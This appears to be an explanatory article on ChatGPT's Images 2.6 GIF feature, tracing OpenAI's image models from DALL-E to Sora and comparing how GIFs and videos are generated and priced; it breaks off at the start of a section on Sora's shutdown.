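# ChatGPT's GIF feature and OpenAI's return to moving images after Sora

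## What are ChatGPT Images, Sora and animated GIFs?

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released Images 2.6, a new version of its system for making pictures. It is the first version OpenAI has described as making GIFs, short silent animations that repeat. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI suggested animating a brand mascot or turning a product photo into a loop, and reported that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. The release came about six months after OpenAI took down Sora, its AI video product.

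### Frames, loops and models

A moving picture is a series of still pictures, called frames, that change quickly enough for the viewer to see movement. A cartoon cat can blink in three frames: eyes open, half shut and shut. The frame rate is the number of frames that appear each second. Cinemas have long run film at 24 frames a second, so a 20-second clip at that rate has 480 frames, while a two-second animation at 10 frames a second has only 20.

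The GIF is an old image file format that can hold several frames and play them in a loop, without sound, returning to the first frame after the last. In everyday speech, the word now means the animations themselves. A candle flame loops well because its flickers look alike and hide the join, but a man walking across a room would jump back to the door each time.

An image model is an AI model that produces still pictures. A user types a request, called a prompt, such as "a frog beside a lemon", and gets one picture of that scene. A video model produces continuous footage. With the same prompt, the frog might hop over the lemon, and it has to remain the same frog from the first frame to the last and land where a real frog would. The two kinds of model overlap. Someone can play several pictures from an image model in sequence, and OpenAI's first video model could animate a single still.

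Most people use these models through an app or a website. Developers usually use an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model, and pay for the results. Microsoft's *Video generation*, a guide for developers using Sora, describes a typical exchange in which the developer's program submits a prompt and the desired format, then checks on the job until the finished clip is ready to download. An online shop could generate pictures for its catalogue the same way, without its staff opening ChatGPT.

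The third place OpenAI offers Images 2.6 is Codex, its AI agent for programming. Someone building a website can have Codex write the page and make the illustration at the top. After an earlier release in 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* described designers producing mock-ups in the same workspace they use for code and slides.

Making any of these takes compute, the processor time that companies need to train and run AI models. A video generally takes far more than a picture because it has so many frames. Users notice compute mainly as waiting times and quotas. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), for example, described the allowance for free video-making as generous but "subject to compute constraints".

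### Still pictures: DALL-E to ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's text-to-image models began in 2021 with DALL-E, named after the painter Salvador Dalí and Pixar's robot WALL-E. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text* led with a picture made from the prompt "an illustration of a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog". The model was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and had 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It could combine unrelated things, such as a cube and the texture of a porcupine.

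Two more versions followed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's image generation capabilities* (2025), DALL-E 3, released in 2023, powered ChatGPT's image tool until March 2025. ChatGPT passed a written description to DALL-E 3, a separate model that generated the image.

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E with GPT-4o, the model that was already answering people's questions in ChatGPT. GPT-4o is multimodal, meaning it handles both text and pictures. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI attributed the change to its long-held belief that image generation "should be a primary capability of our language models". The change let users upload a photo and ask for one edit after another, with the model drawing on the whole conversation. GPT-4o was also better at putting legible words into a picture, and OpenAI said it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in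 one scene, against five to eight for other systems. But it was slow, often taking up to a minute per image.

OpenAI made the new generator the default for free and paying users. People who preferred DALL-E could still use it, but only as a separate add-on within ChatGPT.

The launch announcement had focused on what OpenAI called "workhorse imagery", such as logos and diagrams. But people uploaded wedding photos, pictures of their pets and well-known internet memes, and asked ChatGPT to redraw them in the soft, hand-painted style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. The results spread across social media within days. A Ghibli-style portrait took no skill and hardly any prompting, and the friends and relatives who appeared in it were an obvious audience.

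It is harder to say how many people the craze brought to ChatGPT. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) put the gain at 100 million new users in a week. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* gave a more cautious account, in which the model "reportedly" helped to bring in millions. Even the lower figure would make it an unusually successful feature, and OpenAI had not needed to build a new app to attract those users. In April 2025 the company began selling the same technology to developers through its API as gpt-image-1.

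Willison judged that Google's image model Nano Banana had overtaken ChatGPT's by the end of the year, and that its successor, Nano Banana Pro, had widened the gap in November.

OpenAI's next big release came on 16 December 2025, when *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced a model that worked up to four times faster and followed instructions more reliably. To demonstrate how well it followed instructions, OpenAI had the old and new models each fill a grid of 36 squares with specified items, including a steaming dumpling, a subway token and the number 13. OpenAI sold the new model to developers as GPT Image 1.5 and charged 20 per cent less than before for image inputs and outputs.

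The same release added a section for images to the ChatGPT sidebar, with dozens of preset filters and prompts that let users apply a style without writing anything. OpenAI promised to update them as trends changed. A menu of fashionable styles was a sensible thing to build after the Ghibli episode, though OpenAI did not say it had that episode in mind.

Both 2025 releases emphasized consistency between images, which also matters for animation. In March, OpenAI gave the example of a video-game character who keeps the same appearance while a designer tries out changes. In December, it said the new model changed only what the user asked it to change and kept lighting, composition and people's appearance consistent over a series of edits. OpenAI marketed this consistency to people editing photos and to shops that need many views of one product, but a set of pictures showing the same character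 in slightly different poses is also most of what a simple animation requires. OpenAI continued this line of still-image products with Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September, and the GIF feature came out of it in November.

### Video: the first Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that turned a typed description into up to a minute of video, on 15 February 2024. The samples included woolly mammoths crossing a snowy meadow and two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee. Judging by the headlines, the reception was close to awe. Typical examples were Tom's Guide's *OpenAI Sora can create jaw-dropping videos from text prompts* and Fortune's *AI just took another huge step* (Hetzner, 2024).

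OpenAI let very few people try Sora: red teamers, who attack a system to find out how people might misuse it, and some artists, designers and film-makers. The company was fairly open about what went wrong. *Creating video from text* included a clip in which archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that will not hold its shape, and another in which extra pups appear from nowhere in a litter of playing wolf pups. OpenAI also warned that a character might bite a cookie and leave no mark on it.

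Still images mostly avoid failures of this kind. An image of a person holding a cookie only has to look right once, but in a video, a bite taken in one second has to show in the next. Sora partly addressed this problem by processing many frames together, so a subject could leave the shot and come back looking the same. It generated a clip by starting with noise that resembled television static and removing it step by step. It could also animate an existing still image, which is close to what ChatGPT's users now ask for when they turn a photo into a GIF.

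OpenAI had larger hopes for video than entertainment. It described Sora as a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world", an ability it called an important milestone toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. OpenAI had no such ambition for its image tools, which it marketed as useful and fun.

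The public version, released ten months later on 9 December 2024, was more modest than the demonstration. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the new version, Sora Turbo, ran much faster than the February model, but clips were limited to 20 seconds and a resolution of 1080p, the standard for high-definition television. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the cheaper of the two plans that included Sora, could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, a much lower resolution, or fewer at 720p. The Pro plan allowed ten times as much use. OpenAI did not offer Sora to anyone under 18 or, at first, to users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

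OpenAI acknowledged that the model often got physics wrong and handled complicated actions poorly over long stretches. It said it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone, and a year after DALL-E 3 arrived in ChatGPT, it still limited how many videos users could make each month.

Sora had its own website, sora.com, with tools that a chat window lacked, including a storyboard where users could specify what should happen at particular frames. The site also had two feeds of other people's work, Featured and Recent. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that added speech and sound effects, along with a much more social iPhone app where people could put themselves and their friends into AI videos, remix one another's clips and scroll through a feed of them.

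### A feature and a destination

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was running its two lines of visual products quite differently. Image generation was a feature of ChatGPT. Someone planning a birthday party in the chat could ask for an invitation with a dinosaur on it, then go back to the guest list. People who shared their images did so on other companies' networks, as they had with the Ghibli portraits.

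Sora was a social app, so it depended on people installing it, finding their friends there and coming back to a feed with enough good clips. Before the launch, the Sora team told reporters that they had built the app for creativity over passive viewing and saw it as a tool for real-life friends, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Meta had released Vibes, its own app for sharing AI videos, only the week before. OpenAI was therefore competing in social media with the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and every post on Sora used scarce compute.

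Sora and ChatGPT's image generation were never completely separate. ChatGPT subscriptions included Sora from the start, and from March 2025 people could also use the GPT-4o image generator inside Sora. The staff overlapped too. OpenAI listed Bill Peebles, its Sora lead, among the project leaders for the December 2025 image release. Researchers could easily have shared what they learned about video with the people working on still images, although the credits alone don't show how much they did.

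For customers, ChatGPT Images and the Sora app were separate products. OpenAI could close Sora without affecting someone who used ChatGPT to make birthday invitations, and ChatGPT users could get a new kind of picture without joining another social network.

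## What can the GIF feature do, and who can use it?

People make GIFs by asking for them in the ordinary ChatGPT message box. Mstimaj's *How to make a GIF in ChatGPT*, a tutorial from 28 November 2026, uses the example of a gingerbread man dancing on a kitchen counter. ChatGPT makes a still picture if the user describes only the scene, so the user has to ask for a GIF to see the gingerbread man move.

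### From request to loop

When the user types the word GIF in the message box, four buttons appear below it. They set the number of images, the style, the subject and the aspect ratio (the shape of the picture, such as upright for a phone). Mstimaj ignored all of them and thought the result was fine.

Users can start a GIF from words, an uploaded photo of a person or product, or an uploaded drawing. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, an owl drawn by hand on lined paper became a moving cartoon owl. Users can also draw inside ChatGPT with Sketch, a tool OpenAI added in September and described in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*.

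While the user waits, ChatGPT shows a tile of small dots that light up blue, with a counter in the corner climbing toward 100. Mstimaj said the wait was usually a couple of minutes. The Chinese technology site ifanr timed one GIF at about 1 minute 6 seconds in *GPT Images 2.6 突然发布，蓝色大肥鱼实现 GIF 表情包自由* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI gives six seconds as the fastest time for one low-quality still image from Flare, the quicker of the two versions of the model it sells to developers.

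ChatGPT doesn't always make GIFs the same way. In one of Mstimaj's runs, it made a still image first and then turned that into a loop, explaining each step. In another run the same morning, it delivered a finished GIF with no commentary. Both times the user got a downloadable GIF file, which plays automatically in a message, email or web page. Users can also share a GIF from within ChatGPT, according to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT will now make you animated GIFs* (2026), which gives a dancing cat as its sample request.

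People were already making GIFs with ChatGPT before November, but it took more work. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, described saving ten pictures from the chat, numbering them and uploading them in a zip file for ChatGPT to combine. To smooth the loop, the post suggested adding copies of some of the middle pictures at the end, so that the movement ran backward to its starting point. Tom's Guide's *You can make GIFs using ChatGPT* described a simpler method, but said readers might still need a site such as GIPHY to turn their frames into something they could share.

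The older results could also be crude. In *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, Android Authority reporter Karandeep Singh Oberoi (2026) did not consider them truly animated, because ChatGPT only simulated movement with two slightly different frames. ChatGPT could therefore already make GIFs of some kind before Images 2.6, which let users get several matching frames from a single request and adjust them in the same window.

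### An office worker in six frames

The easiest launch example to follow comes from OpenArt, a platform for making AI art, and shows a small cartoon office worker who breaks down in tears as share prices fall. Judging by 爱范儿's account of the prompt, OpenArt described the character, asked for a fixed camera and a set number of frames, and covered how each frame should lead to the next and how the loop should restart without a visible jump.

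The worker, background and camera angle stay the same across the finished GIF's six frames, and small changes in the worker's pose show the breakdown. OpenArt made a six-frame companion piece with the same structure, in which a character celebrates because shares have gone up. Coco Mao, OpenArt's co-founder and chief executive, said in OpenAI's post that creators could now make this kind of content, which she considers native to social media, with one prompt.

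爱范儿 took the example as a sign that the model has some ability to plan an animation. That seems fair, though OpenArt had done much of the planning itself by choosing the camera, the frames and the join. Someone who types one line leaves those choices to ChatGPT. Mstimaj typed a one-line request for a dancing Santa and got one dancing in front of a fireplace.

### Adjusting the result

Users can set the playback speed from half to double the normal rate, according to Oberoi. Slowing a GIF down keeps each frame on screen longer without adding any frames, so a six-frame animation is likely to look jerkier at half speed.

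The user can also look through the frames one by one in a viewer and change a single frame, which is probably the most useful of the controls. If the cartoon owl is missing an eye in the fourth frame, the user can repair that frame and keep the other five. The repaired frame may not quite match the ones on either side, though, which would make the owl flicker each time the loop repeats. gen-ai.news called the overall control modest.

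ChatGPT's existing tools for still pictures remain available. Oberoi mentions the box for typing an edit and the options to resize a picture or remove something from it. In September, OpenAI also let users place comments directly on an image to mark the part they wanted to change.

Images 2.6 also lets users save a reference image for ChatGPT to keep using as a guide, so they no longer have to upload it again for every edit. This helps anyone who wants the same character in more than one GIF. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*, Graham Barlow found GIFs the more interesting novelty at first, but thought saved references could be more useful in the long run.

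Suppose a bakery has a cartoon loaf as its mascot and wants one GIF of it waving and another of it falling asleep. If the owner describes the loaf from scratch each time, the position of its eyes or the colour of its crust may change. If she makes each new GIF from the last one, small errors can build up. With a saved reference, ChatGPT can use the original for both requests. Barlow describes the feature as a convenience for people making many edits, so the benefit to a set of GIFs is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

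A reference image isn't enough, because the loaf also has to look the same throughout each GIF. *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) relayed OpenAI's assurance that the model is consistent enough for flipbook-style animation with a recognizable subject. That is a modest standard, because a character can be recognizable in every frame even if a shirt button appears and disappears.

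### What testers asked for, and what they got

Barlow tried the feature on a photo of his cat, Chester. Halloween had just passed, so he used a fairly simple prompt to ask for a picture on that theme. TechRadar's headline for the article was about turning the cat into a GIF.

爱范儿 ran a longer set of tests. It first used a fat blue fish, a meme then popular in China and associated with the AI company DeepSeek, and made it look shocked, give a cheeky thumbs-up and eat a bowl of rice. It then tried short stories, including a six-frame loop of a cartoon apprentice magician who waves a wand, loses control of the spell, gets a face full of soot, shakes it off and returns to the opening pose. That return connects the end of the loop to its beginning. 爱范儿 reported that the model followed the sequence fairly completely.

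A second six-frame prompt described a ginger cat that kneads dough like a human baker, sneezes, gets dough stuck on its nose and licks it off. 爱范儿 judged that the model basically reproduced these actions and kept the cosy bakery background fairly consistent. In the test that took just over a minute, the site uploaded a black-and-white line drawing of a bird. The model kept the line style, added only a pink blush to the cheeks, and made the bird blink and hop while hearts floated out.

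The technology desk at ifeng (凤凰网), a Chinese news site, reported more mixed results in *6秒出图、一句话生成GIF，OpenAI要和美图秀秀们抢生意了* (2026). Its writers thought some of their GIFs were quite good, particularly those of animals and cartoon characters, such as a dancing cat. But when they asked for Elon Musk doing a quick dodging dance step, they thought the man didn't look like Musk and the movement wasn't the step they had requested.

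The tests suggest that the model does cartoons well and real people badly, but the Musk prompt was also hard for two other reasons. Musk's face is well known, so errors in it are easier to notice than errors in the face of an invented magician. The prompt also required a specific full-body dance, while most of the successful prompts required simpler actions such as a blink, a hop or a sneeze. OpenAI's rules on depicting real people might have affected the result too. A photo of an ordinary person waving would better test whether the model struggles with real people, and a cartoon bear doing the same dance would better test whether it struggles with complex movement.

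These were also quick trials by reporters the day after the launch. The reporters published the GIFs they found worth showing and did not count how many attempts each took. The tests are good evidence that the feature can produce a charming cat, but we can't infer much from them about how often it does.

爱范儿 concluded that Images 2.6 suits short loops with small movements and belongs to a different line of products from models for long videos with complicated camera work or more of a story. The other tests don't contradict this.

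### Uses

The uses OpenAI has promoted fit the same description. Besides mascots and product loops, 爱范儿 lists reaction GIFs for social media, marketing material and early storyboards among the uses shown in OpenAI's examples. A storyboard is a set of rough drawings that film-makers use to plan a scene, and a few moving frames could give them an idea of the timing before anyone films or fully animates it.

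When the feature launched, Town, a start-up that makes an AI office assistant, already had a GIF in its product. Town used Images 2.6 to animate its character Monty, who appears above the text box while the user waits for a reply. This is a nearly ideal use of the feature, because the animation only needs to show a small, pleasant action that can repeat if the reply is slow.

Most people will probably use the feature to make reaction GIFs, short clips sent in place of a written reply. Oberoi normally takes his from Giphy and Tenor, two large online collections, and liked the idea of making animations of himself looking happy, angry or surprised. In *You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT*, a how-to for Engadget, Carson (2026) suggested the feature to readers who felt that the clip of Homer Simpson backing into a hedge was overused. But a familiar clip has an advantage over a new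 one, because much of the joke is that the recipient has seen it before.

Product loops need more care. Mstimaj suggests showing an item for sale as it slowly turns. If the seller uploads only a photo of the front, the model has to make up the back, and a shopper can't tell that the stitching on the far side of a handbag is invented. A gentler movement, such as steam rising from a mug, would avoid the problem.

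### Length, size and sound

Six is the only frame count that recurs in the published examples. Both of OpenArt's GIFs have six frames, and 爱范儿 asked for six in its magician and baker tests, though it may have copied the number from OpenAI's examples. These examples don't establish a maximum, and Oberoi and 凤凰网 both describe the controls without giving one.

They also don't give a maximum length in seconds. At cinema's 24 frames per second, six frames last a quarter of a second and a 10-second animation needs 240. With far fewer frames, a 10-second animation would look more like a slide show.

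The settings let users choose a GIF's shape, but neither Oberoi nor 凤凰网 gives its resolution in pixels. The GIF format itself has no sound and normally limits each frame to 256 colours. Flat cartoons still look good within that limit, but photographs have gradual changes of tone that can turn into visible bands or speckles.

### Who can use it

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on every ChatGPT plan, including Free, according to TechRadar. Oberoi reported that it was rolling out to all ChatGPT and Codex users on web, desktop and mobile. Developers can use it through the API.

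The release came in stages that seem to have been short. In an article published on the afternoon of 4 November, New York time, Oberoi described the update as rolling out but the GIF tool as "not out yet". Less than nine hours later, 爱范儿 had published its own GIFs. 凤凰网 reported that many people noticed the new ability on the morning of 5 November, Beijing time. By 8 November, *OpenAI เปิด Images 2.6* (2026), from the Thai business newspaper Krungthep Turakij (bangkokbiznews), described Images 2.6 as open worldwide.

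Every plan includes the GIF feature, but some plans may allow more GIFs than others. OpenAI set different quotas for Sora, giving Pro subscribers ten times the allowance of Plus subscribers, and it could do the same for GIFs. Neither Oberoi nor 凤凰网 reports how many GIFs Free users can make per day.

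## How does making a GIF differ from generating a video?

A GIF from ChatGPT and a clip from Sora can show the same thing, such as a monkey lifting a lantern, but they differ in file format and in how an AI model makes the pictures.

### Inside a GIF file

CompuServe, an American online service, introduced the GIF in 1987 so that people could send colour pictures over slow telephone lines.

Each frame of a GIF can have its own palette, a table of up to 256 colours. Each pixel is stored as one byte, a number from 0 to 255, which the browser or messaging app looks up in the table to find the colour. A typical digital photo uses three bytes per pixel and can draw on about 16.8 million colours, so software that converts a photo to a GIF has to choose the 256 that best reproduce it. In a picture of a sunset, most of the table goes to oranges and pinks, so a small green boat may come out brown.

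Each frame also has a delay, measured in hundredths of a second. An animator can hold a surprised face for a full second and hurry through the frames before it. Another setting controls how many times the animation repeats, and zero makes it loop forever.

Video formats such as MP4 save space by storing most frames as changes from neighbouring frames. If a ball rolls across a lawn, the file mostly records that the ball has moved. A GIF can leave out the parts of a frame that haven't changed, but it can't record movement, so long GIFs get very large. A ten-second GIF at 30 frames per second and 512 by 512 pixels is about 79 megabytes before compression.

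Anyone can convert a video to a GIF, and many popular reaction GIFs began as film or television clips. The GIF format alone therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT used an image model or a video model.

According to *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide to its image API, developers can make GIFs with 2 to 16 frames, and the default is 9. Each frame can stay on screen for between 20 milliseconds and two seconds. The default is 200 milliseconds, so a GIF with default settings plays at five frames per second and lasts 1.8 seconds. The longest possible GIF, with 16 frames at two seconds each, lasts 32 seconds. ChatGPT's own limits may be different.

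### Making an animation from stills

OpenAI hasn't explained how Images 2.6 makes a GIF, but any good image model can produce one as a set of matching stills. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a nine-frame worked example in which a monkey in an olive-green hooded coat stands in a snowy forest, raises a glowing paper lantern, looks up, blinks and lowers the lantern.

The first step is to divide the action into poses. The monkey might hold the lantern at its chest in frame 1, level with its chin in frame 3 and at the highest point in frame 5. It could then blink in frame 6 and lower the lantern in the remaining frames. A language model can write such a list from a one-line request.

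The image model then draws the opening frame, which sets the look of the coat, the trees and the light. It uses that frame as a reference for the others, with an instruction to change only the pose. It can draw them one at a time, or draw all nine on a single sheet for other software to cut apart. Finally, ordinary software reduces the colours to a palette, sets the delays between frames and writes the file. People who made GIFs in ChatGPT before November organized much of this by hand.

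OpenAI's image models could already do most of what making a GIF requires. According to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the April version could make up to eight images from one request, each building on the last, with consistent characters and objects. In September, OpenAI said Images 2.5 was better at preserving the subjects of reference photos and more reliable over several rounds of editing.

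### How the stills go wrong

The most obvious failure is a face or a coat that changes between frames. gen-ai.news called consistency the key technical challenge, because a character whose appearance shifts makes the whole animation look unstable. A slightly long nose on the monkey hardly matters in a single picture, but if only some frames have it, the nose appears to grow and shrink each time the 1.8-second loop repeats.

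OpenAI still says its image models may "occasionally struggle" to keep recurring characters consistent across multiple generations. That warning covers images from separate requests, so it doesn't show how often the frames within one GIF are inconsistent.

The method suits short loops because a long animation has many more frames that can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each new frame has a 99 per cent chance of matching the opening frame closely enough, regardless of the other frames. The chance that every later frame matches is then about 95 per cent for a six-frame GIF and about 5 per cent for a 300-frame clip. Real errors don't occur independently like this, so the actual odds would differ.

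A model can instead draw each frame from the one before, which makes the movement smoother but lets small errors build up. Video generators have the same problem. According to *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025), systems that generate new frames from a limited number of earlier ones can continue indefinitely, but they have limited memory and their output drifts. For example, a red door that leaves the shot might be blue when it reappears a minute later.

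An image model can also draw each pose well but space the poses too far apart. If a windmill with four identical blades makes one full turn in six frames, it moves 60 degrees each time. That produces exactly the same picture as turning 30 degrees backward, so most viewers will see the mill turning the wrong way. Since the blades are identical, a quarter turn is enough to bring back the opening picture. The six frames only need to cover 90 degrees, at 15 degrees each, and the mill then turns smoothly in the right direction.

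A loop can also fail to close. The windmill's sixth frame should stop at 75 degrees, one step before the picture matches the first frame again. If it goes all the way to 90, the same picture appears twice in a row and the windmill seems to pause on every cycle. If it stops at 50, the windmill jumps when the loop restarts.

OpenAI advises developers to give the subject a starting pose to return to and to say whether the camera should move. The monkey prompt does both and also asks for the lantern to stay in the monkey's hands. A still camera makes the job easier because the forest can be identical in every frame, but if the forest shifts by even a few pixels between frames, the trees will seem to shake. For still pictures, OpenAI suggests pasting an approved edit into the original when the rest has to stay exactly the same. The same method would keep a GIF's background steady, although OpenAI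 doesn't say whether ChatGPT uses it.

### How Sora made a clip

A video model such as Sora works on the whole clip at once. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report OpenAI published alongside the first Sora demonstration, describes the main steps but leaves out the details of the model and its implementation.

OpenAI trained a network to compress footage in space and time. The network produces a smaller block of numbers, called a latent representation, from which a second network can rebuild the footage. OpenAI then divided this block into spacetime patches. Each patch covers a small area of the picture for a short time, so one might contain the monkey's left ear over a few frames. Sora uses patches the way a language model uses tokens, which are small pieces of text.

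OpenAI then added random noise to the patches and trained Sora to predict the clean versions from the noisy ones and a written description of the footage. OpenAI also had another model write detailed captions for all the training videos, which made Sora follow prompts more closely.

Sora starts with a block of patches of random noise, and the block's dimensions set the clip's shape and length. It removes noise from all the patches together, over many steps, until they form a compressed video. The monkey's first and last poses therefore take shape at the same time, rather than one frame after another. The second network, called a decoder, then turns the patches into ordinary frames.

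The same system can make a still image from a block one frame deep. OpenAI treated images as one-frame videos and trained Sora on both images and videos.

Sora removes the noise with a diffusion transformer. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) presented this design for still images, and Peebles later became OpenAI's Sora lead. Most earlier diffusion image generators used a network called a U-Net. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Attention, the transformer's central operation, lets each patch use information from every other patch.

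"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" found that more computation produced better images. Quality rose consistently with a larger network or when each image was divided into more patches. The measure of quality was FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower. The largest model scored 2.27 on a standard test with small images, the best result for any diffusion model at the time. OpenAI found a similar pattern in Sora, whose samples improved markedly as training compute increased.

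This design remains common. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey from August, lists diffusion transformers among the dominant model families and finds that nearly all large image and video generators work on compressed representations. OpenAI probably kept the approach for Sora 2. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Peebles and two colleagues, *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the host said they would discuss "spacetime tokens".

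### Why joint generation is smoother and costs more

When Sora works on the middle of the monkey clip, it can use information from earlier and later frames. If the lantern drifts too far left, the model can adjust its whole path while every frame is still noisy. A system that has already finished the first five frames can only try to correct the error in the sixth.

Training also matters, because Sora learned from footage that shows how quickly arms rise and how coats swing. A still photo of a monkey holding up a lantern contains much less information about how the monkey raised it.

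More than two years before it offered GIFs in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that its video model Sora could also make seamless loops by extending a clip forward and backward in time until the ends met.

Joint generation doesn't guarantee consistency, as the extra wolf pups in Sora's first samples showed. OpenAI admitted that the model also handled shattering glass badly. *ORV 4D Occupancy centric Robot Video Generation* (2026) reports that generated robot videos still frequently lack consistency over time. Robots are a particularly demanding subject because the arm has to follow commands as well as look right.

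The extra computation comes largely from attention, which compares patches of the frames with one another. If each frame has P patches, comparing every patch in a frame with every other takes roughly P² comparisons, so N separate frames take about N × P². If the model processes all N frames together, it has N × P patches and needs about (N × P)² comparisons, which is N times as many.

With 1,000 patches per frame, processing six stills separately takes 6 million comparisons between patches, and processing them together takes 36 million. Processing 300 frames together takes 90 billion. If compression over time lets each patch cover four frames, the clip has 75 layers of patches instead of 300, and the total falls to about 5.6 billion. That is still more than 150 times the total for six frames together, and the model repeats the comparisons at every step of removing noise.

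These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published Sora's patch counts. The real gap is probably smaller, because other parts of a transformer's work grow only in proportion to the number of patches and engineers can skip some of the comparisons, but long clips still take a lot of computation.

### What kind of model makes ChatGPT's GIFs?

OpenAI has published very little about the design of Images 2.6. At launch, it presented GIFs as a way to "bring motion to your images", in a release about image generation. Its prompting guide for developers describes Flare as the smaller model and Sunburst as the base model. Both have a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before it draws. These details don't show whether the model works on frames separately or together.

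OpenAI was more open about its earlier image models. *GPT Image 1*, an OpenAI reference page for developers, called the model of that name a "natively multimodal language model". *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as autoregressive, meaning that it predicted each part of an image from the parts it had already generated. DALL-E 3, by contrast, was a diffusion model.

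It isn't clear how much of that design remains. OpenAI said in a mid-November version of *Image generation* that models before GPT-Image-2, the developers' name for Images 2.0, began by producing specialized image tokens, but it didn't say what the later models do. OpenAI still charges for Images 2.6 by the token, though that is poor evidence about the model's architecture.

ChatGPT's frame editor is weak evidence that its GIFs are made as sets of still images. Users can change one frame and leave the others alone, but software can split any video into frames, and an image model could then edit one of them. The name "Images" is also weak evidence, since OpenAI could use a video model in a feature with that name.

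The size limits suggest that the model may draw all of a GIF's frames together as one image. According to OpenAI, the frames have to fit within a total pixel limit for the request, so a developer who wants larger frames may have to accept fewer of them. Each frame of the monkey GIF measures 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 in all, which is well below the 655,360-pixel minimum for an ordinary still from the same model. Nine such frames total 2,359,296 pixels, which is well within the range allowed for one still. The default of nine frames would also fill a three-by-three grid, and the maximum of 16 would fill a four-by-four grid.

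All of this would make sense if the model drew every frame in one large image and software then cut it up. OpenAI hasn't said that it does this, and there are more ordinary explanations. The company may have chosen sixteen simply to limit costs.

If the guess is right, Images 2.6 also generates its frames jointly in a limited sense, because they are parts of one picture. This would help keep the monkey's coat the same green in every frame. But the model would still lack Sora's training on moving footage, and one picture would have room for only a few frames.

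The GIF feature most likely uses an image model to make a small set of matching stills. A small video model could produce the same files, though, and the public evidence doesn't rule that out.

### Six frames against 300

A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, 50 times as many as a six-frame loop like OpenArt's weeping office worker. At OpenAI's default speed, the six frames last 1.2 seconds, so the loop plays about eight times in ten seconds.

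Developers pay $30 per million image output tokens for Images 2.6. An example in OpenAI's price calculator uses 824 tokens for one image, or about 2.5 cents. OpenAI explains how it bills for several other things, including SVG files (graphics that stay sharp at any size), but it gives no rule for GIFs, so any estimate of a GIF's price depends on an assumption.

The six-frame loop costs about 2.5 cents if OpenAI bills the GIF as one image of that kind, or about 15 cents (4,944 tokens) if it bills each frame as a separate image. The shared pixel budget makes a cost closer to the lower figure more plausible, but doesn't prove it.

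The price could be much higher or lower depending on image size and quality. Segmind, which sells access to AI models, calculated in *GPT Image 2.5 API* that five combinations of size and quality used between 200 and 3,340 output tokens per image, or 0.6 to 10 cents each at OpenAI's rate. If Images 2.6 uses a similar number of tokens, six separately billed frames would cost between 3.6 and 60 cents. They would have cost far more on the April model, since Segmind found that version 2.5 had cut token use to about a quarter.

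The prompt adds almost nothing to the cost. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists text at $5 per million tokens, so a prompt of 100 tokens costs a twentieth of a cent. The rate for reference photos is higher, at $8 per million tokens.

When OpenAI opened the Sora 2 API in October 2025, it charged developers 10 cents per second for standard 720p video, or $1 for ten seconds. The Pro version started at 30 cents per second, or $3 for the same length.

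| | Six-frame GIF, billed as one image | Six-frame GIF, billed by the frame | Ten seconds of standard Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| Length before repeating | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Estimated price | 2.5 cents | 15 cents | $1 |
| Price per frame | 0.4 cents | 2.5 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Price per second | 2 cents | 12 cents | 10 cents |

On these assumptions, the video costs about seven to 40 times as much as the GIF. But each frame of the video costs less, and if OpenAI bills GIFs by the frame, even a second of video, which includes sound, costs slightly less than a second of GIF. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a model that compresses footage over time doesn't have to produce each one from scratch.

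A GIF saves compute mainly because ChatGPT has to make only six pictures, which the recipient's phone can repeat without using any more of OpenAI's processors. That saving doesn't depend on the exact price, which is an imperfect guide to compute because a company can sell a product for less than it costs to run.

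## Why did OpenAI shut down Sora?

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, less than six months after launching it on 30 September 2025. The company cited growing demand for compute. Reporters also found that people had lost interest in the app, that it was losing money, and that OpenAI had fallen behind a rival in selling AI to programmers and businesses.

### The app's six months

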